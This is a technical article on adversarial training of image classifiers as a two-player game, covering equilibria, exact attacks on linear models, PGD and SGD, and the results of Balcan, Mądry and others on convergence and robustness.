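# Adversarial Training in Theory and Practice: Exact Best Responses versus PGD and SGD

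## Adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a model

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that it still gives right answers when someone slightly alters its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In each round, an attacker searches for the small changes to the training images that hurt the current model most, and the model's parameters are then adjusted to fit the altered images. This resembles a game between two players, and much of the theory assumes that each player always finds the best possible move. In practice, the attacker takes only a few steps of gradient search on the image, and the model takes only one small step on its parameters. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analyzed the exact version of the game for linear models in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They note in closing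 that real training only approximates each player's best move, and that there is no formula for the worst alteration when the model is a neural network.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Training also needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that measures how bad the answer is on an input whose true class is $y$. Gradient methods can't use the simplest loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, because a tiny change to the parameters usually changes no answer, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Practitioners therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability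 that the model assigns to the true class.

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that the model misclassifies, where $\delta$ is a small perturbation and the model classifies $x$ correctly. Most work lets each pixel change by at most a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and keeps it within its valid range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 on a 0-to-255 scale (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary MNIST network in that paper classified 99.2% of test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack within the budget.

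### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put the goal of robust training into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, holds the model fixed and finds the perturbation of one example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation searches for parameters that lower the adversarial loss $\rho(\theta)$.

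The formula is appealing because a low value rules out every allowed attack, including attacks that nobody has invented. Suppose the worst cross-entropy on some example is below $\log 2$. Then the model gives the true class more than half the probability under every perturbation in $S$, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that example. This argument requires the true maximum, because a low loss on the perturbations that a search procedure found doesn't guarantee a low loss on the ones it missed.

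### Moves, best responses and equilibria

To read the formula as a game, let the attacker's move be a function $\delta(x,y)$ that assigns a perturbation within the budget to each labelled example, and let the defender's move be a parameter vector $\theta$. The payoff is the average loss on the perturbed data,

$$U(\delta, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta(x,y), y)\big],$$

which the attacker wants high and the defender wants low. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Choosing a whole function sounds like a much bigger task than perturbing one image, but it comes to the same thing. The choice for one example never constrains the choice for another, so the best function simply uses the worst perturbation for each example, and the min-max problem is $\min_\theta \max_\delta U(\delta,\theta)$.

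A best response is a player's optimal move against the other's current move. For the attacker that is any $\delta$ that maximises $U(\cdot,\theta)$, and for the defender any $\theta$ that minimises $U(\delta,\cdot)$. Alternating best response is the procedure in which the two take turns at this:

$$\delta^{(t)} = \arg\max_\delta U(\delta, \theta^{(t-1)}), \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \arg\min_\theta U(\delta^{(t)}, \theta).$$

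Balcan and colleagues model adversarial training as exactly this procedure, and prove that it can fail to converge even for linear classifiers. A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\delta^*, \theta^*)$ in which each move is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing alone:

$$U(\delta, \theta^*) \le U(\delta^*, \theta^*) \le U(\delta^*, \theta) \quad \text{for all } \delta, \theta.$$

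If alternating best response settles down, it settles at such a pair.

A solution of the min-max problem need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the defender commits to a model first and the attacker then replies to it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, list adversarial training among such sequential games, whose solutions game theorists call Stackelberg equilibria. The defender's choice is optimal given that the attacker will reply afresh to whatever model it picks, but it need not be optimal if the attacker's actual reply is held fixed.

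Jin and colleagues give the payoff $\sin(u+v)$ as an example that has min-max solutions but no equilibrium in fixed moves. The defender picks $u$ to make the payoff small, and the attacker picks $v$ to make it large. The attacker can reach 1 whatever $u$ is, so every $u$ solves the min-max problem, with value 1. If $v$ is held fixed, the defender can shift $u$ by $\pi$ and lower the payoff to −1. The attacker can then shift $v$ to raise it again, so no pair of moves is stable. They also note that a min-max solution always exists when the payoff is continuous and the sets of moves are closed and bounded, whereas an equilibrium in fixed moves may not. The two orders of play give the same value when the payoff is convex in the defender's move and concave in the attacker's, but neural networks satisfy neither condition.

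*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to classification. Half the data have label −1 and sit at 0 on a line. The other half have label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The defender chooses between a left-hand rule, which answers +1 only to the left of −1/2, and a right-hand rule, which answers +1 only to the right of 1/2. Against the left-hand rule, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0. The points at 1 were already wrong, so the error rate is 1. By symmetry, the attacker can also push the right-hand rule's error rate to 1. But once the attacker has committed to beating the left-hand rule, the defender can switch to the right-hand rule and cut the error rate to 1/2 or less. The attacker then sends the points at 0 the other way,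 and the switching never ends. If the defender instead tosses a coin between the rules, the attacker has to guess which way to send the points at 0, and the error rate is 3/4.

The example depends on the defender having only two rules. A third rule that always answers −1 would have an error rate of 1/2 whatever the attacker did, and it would form an equilibrium with an attacker who moves every point to 0. Whether an equilibrium exists therefore depends on which models the defender may choose, and also on the attacker's incentives. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that their two-class game has no equilibrium in fixed moves once the attacker is penalised even slightly for perturbing points. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary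 and the defender can do nothing about it. Balcan and colleagues study the game without a penalty, as standard adversarial training does. Meunier and colleagues show that if both players may randomise, the two orders of play have the same value and approximate equilibria always exist, but their theorem does not cover ordinary adversarial training, which produces a single fixed model.

### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

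For one family of models the attacker's best response takes a line of algebra. Let there be two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the model answer with the sign of the score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. The margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation changes it to

$$y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x + \sum_i y\,w_i\,\delta_i .$$

Each term of the sum involves one feature only, and each $\delta_i$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The smallest possible value of $y\,w_i\,\delta_i$ is $-\epsilon|w_i|$, which the attacker reaches with $\delta_i = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. In vector form the worst perturbation is

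$$\delta^* = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

and it lowers the margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Any loss that never falls as the margin shrinks is at its maximum there.

Let $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (0.5, 0.2)$, $y = +1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The score is $2(0.5) - 0.2 = 0.8$. The worst perturbation is $(-0.1, +0.1)$, which moves the input to $(0.4, 0.3)$ and lowers the score to $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. The drop is $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = 0.1 \times (2+1) = 0.3$. The model still classifies the input correctly, and the attacker would need a budget of about 0.27 to bring the score to zero.

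The formula contains $y$ and $w$ but not $x$, so every example of a class receives the same shift. But the best response is not always unique. Balcan and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, which is zero for any margin of at least 1. An example with a margin of 1.8 under the weights above still has a margin of 1.5 after the worst perturbation, so its loss is zero under every allowed perturbation, and all of them are best responses.

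*Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* solves the attacker's problem for several other losses, limits and models, including two-layer neural networks. Some of the solutions are in closed form, and others require solving an easy optimisation problem. For the deep networks that people train in practice, the attacker has to search for a good perturbation.

### PGD, SGD and the training loop

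The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original input or at a random point within the budget, and repeats

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the input changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects the result back onto the allowed set. With a per-pixel budget, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and then to the valid range. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss. A single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original input is the fast gradient sign method, the best-known one-step attack.

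PGD finds the exact answer on the linear example. With the hinge loss, the sign of the gradient is $(-1, +1)$, so steps of 0.04 move the input from $(0.5, 0.2)$ to $(0.46, 0.24)$ and then $(0.42, 0.28)$. The third step overshoots to $(0.38, 0.32)$, and clipping brings it back to $(0.4, 0.3)$. On a neural network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves, and PGD may stop at a local maximum of the loss.

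The defender uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For a batch of $m$ examples with perturbed inputs $x'_i$ and a step size $\eta$, called the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x'_i, y_i).$$

The gradient treats each $x'_i$ as a fixed input, although the attack that produced it depended on $\theta$. Put together, the usual loop is short:

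```
initialise parameters theta
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of m examples (x_i, y_i)
    for each example in the batch:
        x' = x_i + random perturbation within the budget
        repeat K times:                         # attacker: PGD
            x' = x' + alpha * sign(gradient of L in x')
            clip x' to the budget and the valid range
        x'_i = x'
    g = average over the batch of the gradient
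        of L(theta, x'_i, y_i) in theta
    theta = theta - eta * g                     # defender: SGD
```

Mądry and colleagues used $K = 40$ steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. The steps add up to 0.4 and 14, more than the budgets of 0.3 and 8, so the attack can move from the original image to the edge of the allowed set.

### Four departures from exact play

PGD is an approximate attack, so any perturbation it finds gives only a lower bound on the worst loss. The quality of that bound depends on the step size and the number of steps. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) remark in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that people generally stop the search early during training instead of aiming for the optimum, since every extra step requires another gradient computation for every example.

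The model update is also partial, but this is harder to regard as simply a loss of quality. Alternating best response refits the model completely to the current perturbations before the attacker moves again, whereas SGD takes one small step and lets the attacker reply. If the attack were exact and the loss smooth enough, that step would be a descent step on the adversarial loss $\rho(\theta)$, which already accounts for the attacker's reply. The two procedures may therefore approach different solutions. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) makes the same distinction for strategic classification, where people change their own features to win a favourable decision. There, alternating best responses can approach a Nash equilibrium, while the original problem is to find a Stackelberg equilibrium.

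Adversarial training uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, in place of the error rate. This is safe for the defender, because lowering cross-entropy also lowers an upper bound on the error rate, but it can mislead the attacker. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, construct a case that is easy to put in numbers. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two outcomes. In the first, the true class has probability 0.11, another has 0.09 and the rest have 0.10 each, so the model is right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. In the second, the true class has 0.49 and a rival has 0.51, so the model is wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly picks the first outcome and misses the error.

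Finally, each update uses only one batch. In the game, the attacker perturbs the whole data distribution and the defender minimises the average loss over all of it. In the training loop, the parameters change after every batch, so the perturbations computed during one pass through the data target different models, and the attacker never has even an approximate response to a single model over the full training set.

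## The case for solving the game exactly: linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are a natural place to study exact play because both players can compute their best responses. The attacker has a formula for the worst perturbation, $-y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the defender's refit is a convex problem with a single solution. Balcan and colleagues prove that when both players use these exact moves in every round, the weights can keep changing forever. They also prove that the game has an equilibrium, and that the defender can find a robust classifier by solving one ordinary minimisation problem, without taking turns with the attacker. Adversarial training fails in this setting because each round refits the model completely to an attack on the previous model, and a stronger attack can't fix this because the attack is already optimal.

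### The linear game

The classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, where each coordinate $x_i$ is one feature of the input. Balcan and colleagues assume that the class means are symmetric, so feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in class +1 and $-\mu_i$ in class −1. They also assume that the features are independent of one another within each class. The features can otherwise have almost any distribution, whereas earlier work typically assumed Gaussian ones.

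The loss is that of a soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear method that adds a penalty on large weights to the hinge loss:

$$U(\delta, w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot(x+\delta(x,y)))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The attacker can't change the penalty, which has strength $\lambda$, so the penalty doesn't affect the attacker's choice. It does guarantee that the defender has exactly one best response to every attack.

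A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \epsilon$, because the attacker can then move each class's mean to zero or past it. For example, if a feature has mean 0.01 in class +1 and the budget is 0.02, the attacker can shift the mean to −0.01, so that the feature on average indicates the wrong class.

This definition depends only on the class means, and Balcan and colleagues give two cases in an appendix where that is misleading. In the first, the means are $2.1\epsilon$ apart, so the feature counts as robust, but the attacker can shift the classes until they almost coincide. In the second, the classes have the same mean but very different shapes, so the feature counts as non-robust, although no small shift would make the classes look alike. The SVM gives the second feature zero weight anyway, so the definition suits the linear game better than it would suit a model that could use the difference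 in shape.

### One feature under exact play

Take a single feature with mean 0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, and a budget of 0.02. Suppose that every hinge term is active, which means that every example has a margin below 1. The hinge loss is then just 1 minus the margin. If $m$ is the mean of class +1 after the attack, the defender minimises

$$1 - w\,m + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2,$$

and the best weight is $w = m/\lambda$.

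If the weight starts at any positive value, the attacker moves class +1 down by 0.02, so $m = -0.01$ and the defender refits to $w = -0.01/\lambda$. Because the weight is now negative, the attacker does the most damage by moving class +1 up by 0.02, so $m = 0.03$ and the defender refits to $w = 0.03/\lambda$. The weight is positive again, so the cycle repeats forever. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight alternates between −1 and 3.

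The defender could instead allow for the attacker's reply while choosing the weight. A weight $w$ lets the attacker lower the average margin by $0.02|w|$, so the loss to minimise is

$$1 - 0.01\,w + 0.02\,|w| + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2 .$$

A small positive weight raises this by about $0.01w$ and a small negative one by about $0.03|w|$, so the minimum is at $w = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the worst-case loss including the penalty is 1 at weight 0, 1.035 at weight −1 and 1.075 at weight 3. Both models in the cycle are therefore worse than a model that doesn't use the feature.

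The equilibrium also has weight 0. The attacker shifts each class by 0.01, half the budget, so that both classes have mean zero. The defender then gains nothing by using the feature, and the attacker gains nothing by changing the shift, because no perturbation affects the loss when the weight is 0. If the attacker used the full budget, class +1 would have mean −0.01. The feature would be informative again with its sign reversed, and the defender would do better with a negative weight.

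The equilibrium therefore also depends on how the attacker breaks a tie. Every perturbation is a best response to weight 0, but the closed form picks a perturbation of 0, because the sign of 0 is 0. The defender would then see the original mean of 0.01, choose the weight $0.01/\lambda$, and enter the cycle. So alternating play that uses the formula leaves the equilibrium model even if it starts there.

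### Why the weights change sign

Balcan and colleagues prove that every non-robust feature behaves like this in the linear game, whatever the other features do. A weight that is positive after one round is zero or negative after the next, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive.

The attack moves the mean of the feature across zero, or exactly to it, as in the example. The rest of the proof is a lemma that the SVM's optimal weight on a feature never has the opposite sign to the feature's mean. Suppose class +1 has a negative mean on some feature and the weight is positive. Because the features are independent given the label, we can average the hinge loss over this feature while holding the others fixed. The hinge loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at least as high as the loss with the feature set to its mean. At its mean, the feature lowers the margin, so setting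 the weight to zero doesn't raise the average hinge loss. It also strictly lowers the penalty, so the positive weight can't have been optimal.

A weight that goes from one sign to the other, or to zero, changes by at least its own size. Summing over the non-robust features gives

$$\|w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)}\|_2^2 \ \ge \sum_{i\ \text{non-robust}} \big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2 .$$

Training could still converge if the weights on non-robust features shrank towards zero. Ruling this out requires data on which the defender always has an incentive to use those features.

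### Data that keep the defender on non-robust features

Balcan and colleagues adapt a distribution that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues studied in 2018. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise, so it is robust but sometimes wrong. All the other features are non-robust, with small positive means $\mu_j < \epsilon$. Each predicts the label only weakly, but the sum of thousands of such independent features is almost never wrong, which tempts the defender to use them.

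Let $m$ be the vector of class +1 means after an attack that moves each feature by $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$, and let $\bar\sigma$ be an average of the features' standard deviations $\sigma_i$ that gives more weight to features with large means, $\bar\sigma^2 = \sum_i m_i^2\sigma_i^2 / \|m\|_2^2$. The theorem requires that for every such $m$

$$1 - p \ >\ \frac12\left(\frac{\bar\sigma}{\|m\|_2} + \frac{\lambda}{2\|m\|_2^2}\right) + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\bar\sigma .$$

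The defender's best response then always satisfies

$$\sum_{j\ge 2} w_j^2 \ \ge\ \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{(1-\epsilon)^2 + \sum_{j\ge2}(\mu_j+\epsilon)^2}\ \|w\|_2^2 ,$$

which puts a floor under the share of the squared weight that goes to non-robust features.

The proof compares two classifiers whose weight vectors have the same length, so they have the same penalty. The first classifier relies mainly on the first feature. That feature is wrong on a fraction $1-p$ of examples, where the classifier's hinge loss averages at least 1, so its average hinge loss over all examples is at least $1-p$. The second classifier spreads its weight in proportion to the attacked means $m$, and its hinge loss is at most the right-hand side of the condition. When the condition holds, the second classifier has lower loss, so the first can't be a best response.

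Meeting this condition takes many weak features. Let $p = 0.7$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, and let every non-robust feature have mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. With 40,000 such features, the right-hand side is at most about 0.24, below the 0.3 required, so the theorem applies. The guaranteed share is then only about 2.6% of the squared weight. Adding features makes the condition easier to meet but weakens the guarantee. More features alone don't always suffice, because the last term of the condition contains $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so the penalty must also be strong enough, as Balcan and colleagues note.

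A small share is enough for their purpose, because they also show that the length of the best-response weight vector stays above a fixed positive number. The weight on non-robust features therefore doesn't shrink to zero, so successive models differ by at least a fixed amount and the sequence can't converge. The theorem doesn't describe the path the models take, which could be an exact cycle of two models, as with the single feature, or something more irregular.

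A parallel theorem shows that the defender also relies on the non-robust features in ordinary training on unperturbed data, under a condition equivalent to the one above when $\epsilon > 2\mu_j$. So wherever this theorem predicts that ordinary training ends up relying on non-robust features, exact alternating play also keeps relying on them, with weights whose signs keep changing.

### The equilibrium and its classifier

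The linear game always has an equilibrium in fixed moves, and Balcan and colleagues construct one. We can assume that all the means are non-negative, because we can flip the sign of any feature whose mean is negative. The attacker moves every robust feature by the full budget, $-y\epsilon$, and every non-robust feature by its mean, $-y\mu_j$. The defender plays the SVM solution on the resulting data.

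The defender's classifier is a best response by definition, so only the attacker's shift needs checking. On the attacked data each robust feature still has a positive mean, $\mu_i - \epsilon$, so by the lemma on signs its weight is positive or zero. A shift of $-y\epsilon$ is optimal if the weight is positive and has no effect if it is zero. Each non-robust feature has mean zero in both classes, and a similar argument shows that its weight is exactly zero. The attacker therefore can't gain by changing its shift on any feature.

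The other equilibria don't use non-robust features either. Suppose an equilibrium classifier had a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature. On every example that still has positive loss after the worst perturbation, the attacker's best response is unique and includes the full shift against this feature. The feature then adds at least $|w_i|(\epsilon - |\mu_i|)$ per example to the defender's loss on average, and this amount is never negative. Examples with zero loss under every perturbation are harder to handle, because the attacker may choose any perturbation there. The proof covers these case by case and concludes that dropping the feature doesn't raise the hinge loss and strictly lowers the penalty.

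There is also only one equilibrium classifier. Let $(\delta_u, u)$ and $(\delta_v, v)$ be two equilibria. Applying the equilibrium conditions in turn gives

$$U(\delta_v,u) \le U(\delta_u,u) \le U(\delta_u,v) \le U(\delta_v,v) \le U(\delta_v,u),$$

and since the chain ends where it began, all the values are equal. Then $v$ is as good a reply to $\delta_u$ as $u$ is. The defender has only one best response to any attack, so $u = v$. The attacks may still differ, since the attacker is free to do what it likes on features with zero weight.

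Balcan and colleagues use "robust" to mean that this classifier puts no weight on non-robust features, which doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. In the one-feature game, the equilibrium weight is 0, so the classifier gives every input a score of 0 and predicts no class.

### Optimal adversarial training

Optimal adversarial training (OAT) is the name that Balcan and colleagues give to the calculation that led to weight 0 in the example. It substitutes the closed-form worst perturbation into the loss and minimises the result over the weights:

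$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1 - y\,w\cdot x + \epsilon\|w\|_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ replaces the attacker in this formula and reduces the margin by $\epsilon$ for each unit of weight. A feature adds at most $|\mu_i|$ of average margin per unit of weight, so a non-robust feature never adds more than this term removes. The solution of OAT provably gives such features zero weight in every game of this type.

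OAT and alternating best response use the same attack formula. In alternating play, however, the defender treats the perturbation as a fixed part of the data and can reduce its loss by changing a weight's sign. In OAT the perturbation changes sign along with the weight, which removes this advantage.

The OAT solution is the equilibrium classifier $w^*$. Any classifier $w$ has a loss of at least $U(\delta^*, w^*)$ against the equilibrium attack $\delta^*$, so its worst-case loss is at least that large. The worst-case loss of $w^*$ is exactly $U(\delta^*, w^*)$, so $w^*$ minimises the adversarial loss. It is the only minimiser because the OAT objective is strictly convex. In a game without an equilibrium, OAT would still be well defined, but this argument would not give its solution.

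### Experiments on synthetic data and MNIST

The synthetic experiment uses the distribution from the theorem, with $d = 2{,}000$, $p = 0.7$, a mean and standard deviation of 0.01 for each non-robust feature, and $\epsilon = 0.02$. Balcan and colleagues trained linear models for 50 rounds on 10,000 examples and tested them on 1,000. They computed the attacker's best response exactly, but in each round they updated the defender's weights with Adam, a common variant of SGD, instead of solving the SVM. For a linear model, one can calculate robust accuracy without running an attack, using each test point's distance from the boundary.

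| | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating play | 100% | 0% |
| OAT | about 70% | about 70% |

The 70% is the accuracy the first feature can achieve alone, since it predicts the label correctly with probability 0.7. OAT put much smaller weights on the non-robust features than alternating play did. These weights were not exactly zero, which the authors attribute to the gradient-based optimiser. The weight vector also fluctuated less from round to round under OAT than under alternating play.

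A model whose weights keep changing sign can still classify every clean example correctly. The paper reports that the positive weights were larger than the negative ones, and the one-feature cycle suggests why, since its positive weight is three times the size of its negative one. Suppose that half of the 2,000 weak features have weight 3 and half have weight −1 (only the ratio matters). In class +1 their total contribution to the score averages $1{,}000(0.03) - 1{,}000(0.01) = 20$, with a standard deviation of about 1. After the worst perturbation, each group contributes −30 and the total is −60. The weak features alone would then classify almost every clean example correctly and almost every attacked example incorrectly. The real weights surely aren't this regular, but the calculation accounts for both the 100% accuracy on clean data and the 0% under attack, provided that the weak features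 outweigh the first one.

The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, so these results don't confirm it. The simplified version in the main text assumes $\epsilon > 2\mu_j$, while here $\epsilon = 2\mu_j$. This difference is harmless, because the proof only requires that the attacker's shifts not bring the means closer to zero, and at equality they don't. But the condition on $p$ isn't met. With no shift, the mean vector has length 0.6 and $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.61, so the first term on the right-hand side is already about 0.51. The whole side would have to be below 0.3, which no $\lambda$ can achieve. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the experiment suggests that the failure occurs in more cases than the proof covers.

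The second experiment used real images, training a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. It used 8,000 training and 1,500 test images, a budget of 64/255 (about 0.25) and five gradient steps on the weights per round. At round 10, the OAT model had a robust accuracy of around 80%, against 20% for alternating play. The weights changed by around 0.3 per round under alternating play, almost three times as much as under OAT. At a budget of 96/255, OAT still had about 50% robust accuracy and alternating play had 0%. At 128/255, both had 0%. The gap also depended heavily on the number of gradient steps the model took between attacks.

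Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so this experiment goes beyond the assumptions of the theorems. It therefore gives some support to the general idea that complete refits to a fixed attack are harmful. But 0 versus 1 is about the easiest pair of digits to tell apart, and OAT still has its formula for a linear classifier.

### Why other analyses reach different conclusions about equilibria

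The penalised game of Pinot and colleagues has no equilibrium. The defender can choose the sign of any continuous function, the loss is the error rate, and the attacker is penalised for each point it moves or for the distance it moves them. The attacker therefore moves only the points that it can push across the boundary. This leaves a strip next to the boundary with no points from one class, so the defender's best reply is to assign the strip to the other class. The old attack is then no longer optimal.

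Balcan and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty on the attacker for moving points, which their own game leaves out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the one-feature game with the hinge loss still has an equilibrium when the attacker incurs a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of distance. When the weight equals $\kappa$, a shift towards the boundary raises the loss by exactly as much as the penalty, so the attacker is indifferent between all such shifts and can choose the one that makes the defender's best weight equal to $\kappa$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the attacker moves each class by 0.009 and the defender's weight is 0.1, which is only slightly different from the equilibrium without the penalty.

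The shape of the loss seems to matter at least as much. Meunier and colleagues show that when the loss is convex in the model's parameters and the parameter set is convex, the game has the same value whichever player moves first, even if the defender must commit to a single model. The hinge loss is convex in the weights, so the linear game unsurprisingly has an equilibrium with a fixed classifier. Their result doesn't give this equilibrium directly, because their attacker may randomise and their general framework assumes a bounded loss. Balcan and colleagues construct the equilibrium explicitly, with a fixed attack as well as a fixed classifier.

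Meunier and colleagues also point out a drawback of convexity, citing earlier proofs that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack. For example, suppose a single feature in class +1 equals 0.05 with probability 0.8 and −0.15 with probability 0.2, and class −1 is its mirror image. The mean is 0.01, so with a budget of 0.02 the feature is non-robust, and its equilibrium weight is 0. But a classifier with any positive weight would be right 80% of the time under the worst attack, since a shift of 0.02 can't bring 0.05 below zero. The exact solution to the game therefore discards a useful robust classifier because the loss is the wrong one.

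For the error rate itself, the general existence results need randomised play. The approximate equilibria of Meunier and colleagues become exact ones if some randomised classifier attains the lowest possible worst-case loss. A finite set of candidate models is enough for that. They also give an algorithm for mixing $L$ given models in which the attacker replies to the current mixture and the defender takes one small step on the mixing probabilities. If the attacker's replies are accurate to within $\gamma$ and the loss never exceeds $M$, the best mixture found in $T$ rounds is within

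$$2\gamma + \frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the optimum. So here a partial response by the defender comes with a guarantee, and an imperfect attack costs only a bounded amount. Finding even an approximate worst attack is the hard part, because they note that the exact problem is usually NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

The practical benefit of randomising is less settled. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under an adapted PGD attack for a mixture of two models, against 42% for ordinary adversarial training, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 80%. Meunier and colleagues, using a different network and attack, found that their mixtures gained only a little over one percentage point. Training two models took about four times as long as standard adversarial training. *Towards Optimal Randomized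 Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) nevertheless gives the existence results as its reason for seeking randomised strategies.

In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), Joey Bose and colleagues train a generator, a network that produces adversarial examples, against a representative classifier. The attacker commits first, and at equilibrium its attack is in theory effective against every classifier in the chosen family. This is useful for attacking a model without access to it. Adversarial training addresses a different problem, in which the defender commits first. The order also affects how strong the attack is. Pinot and colleagues show that, in the game with payments and no randomness, an attack built to work against every classifier is always weaker than one built for the classifier it faces.

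In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Ambar Pal and René Vidal keep the classifier fixed and let both the attacker and the defender perturb the input. They prove that a one-step gradient attack and randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input, are best responses to each other and so form a Nash equilibrium. Their result covers binary classifiers whose decision boundary is locally linear, where the best attack direction is easy to find, as it is in the linear game.

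### Exact play as an assumption

The equilibrium results for linear models have so far had little influence on how people train networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), a study of practical adversarial training, describes the game-theoretic literature, including the work of Balcan and colleagues, as limited to toy models and static players. The criticism about toy models is fair, but the one about static players applies better to the equilibrium theorems than to the theorem on sign changes, which follows the play round by round. The study also discusses robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test data falls while the training loss keeps improving. It attributes this to the network falsely memorising non-robust features after the learning rate drops, and notes that a linear model can falsely fit such features in a similar way.

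Balcan and colleagues warn that PGD and SGD may not reach the optimal moves their theorems assume, and they offer the analysis as a foundation for studying the game when that assumption fails. They leave to future work the use of OAT on neural networks, which lack the formula OAT needs.

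## The case that gradient methods solve the problem well enough

The missing formula for neural networks matters less if a simple search finds perturbations nearly as harmful as the worst one. Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that PGD does this. Earlier researchers had expected the attacker's problem to be intractable because a neural network's loss is a highly irregular function of its input, so they replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which leads to a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same images and concluded that it solves the attacker's problem well enough for training, and that SGD can then solve the defender's.

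### Many maxima of similar height

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, starting each run at a random point within the budget. They attacked both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the runs on each image ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset, continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

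The runs ended at different maxima, about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and a budget of 0.3, that distance is about 6.9, compared with 16.8 between opposite corners of the allowed set, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some harmful perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image, so a one-step attack would have moved in roughly the wrong direction.

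The loss has many separate maxima, and it seems to make little difference which one the attacker finds. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the common belief that in ordinary training the loss has many local minima in the parameters, most of them about equally good.

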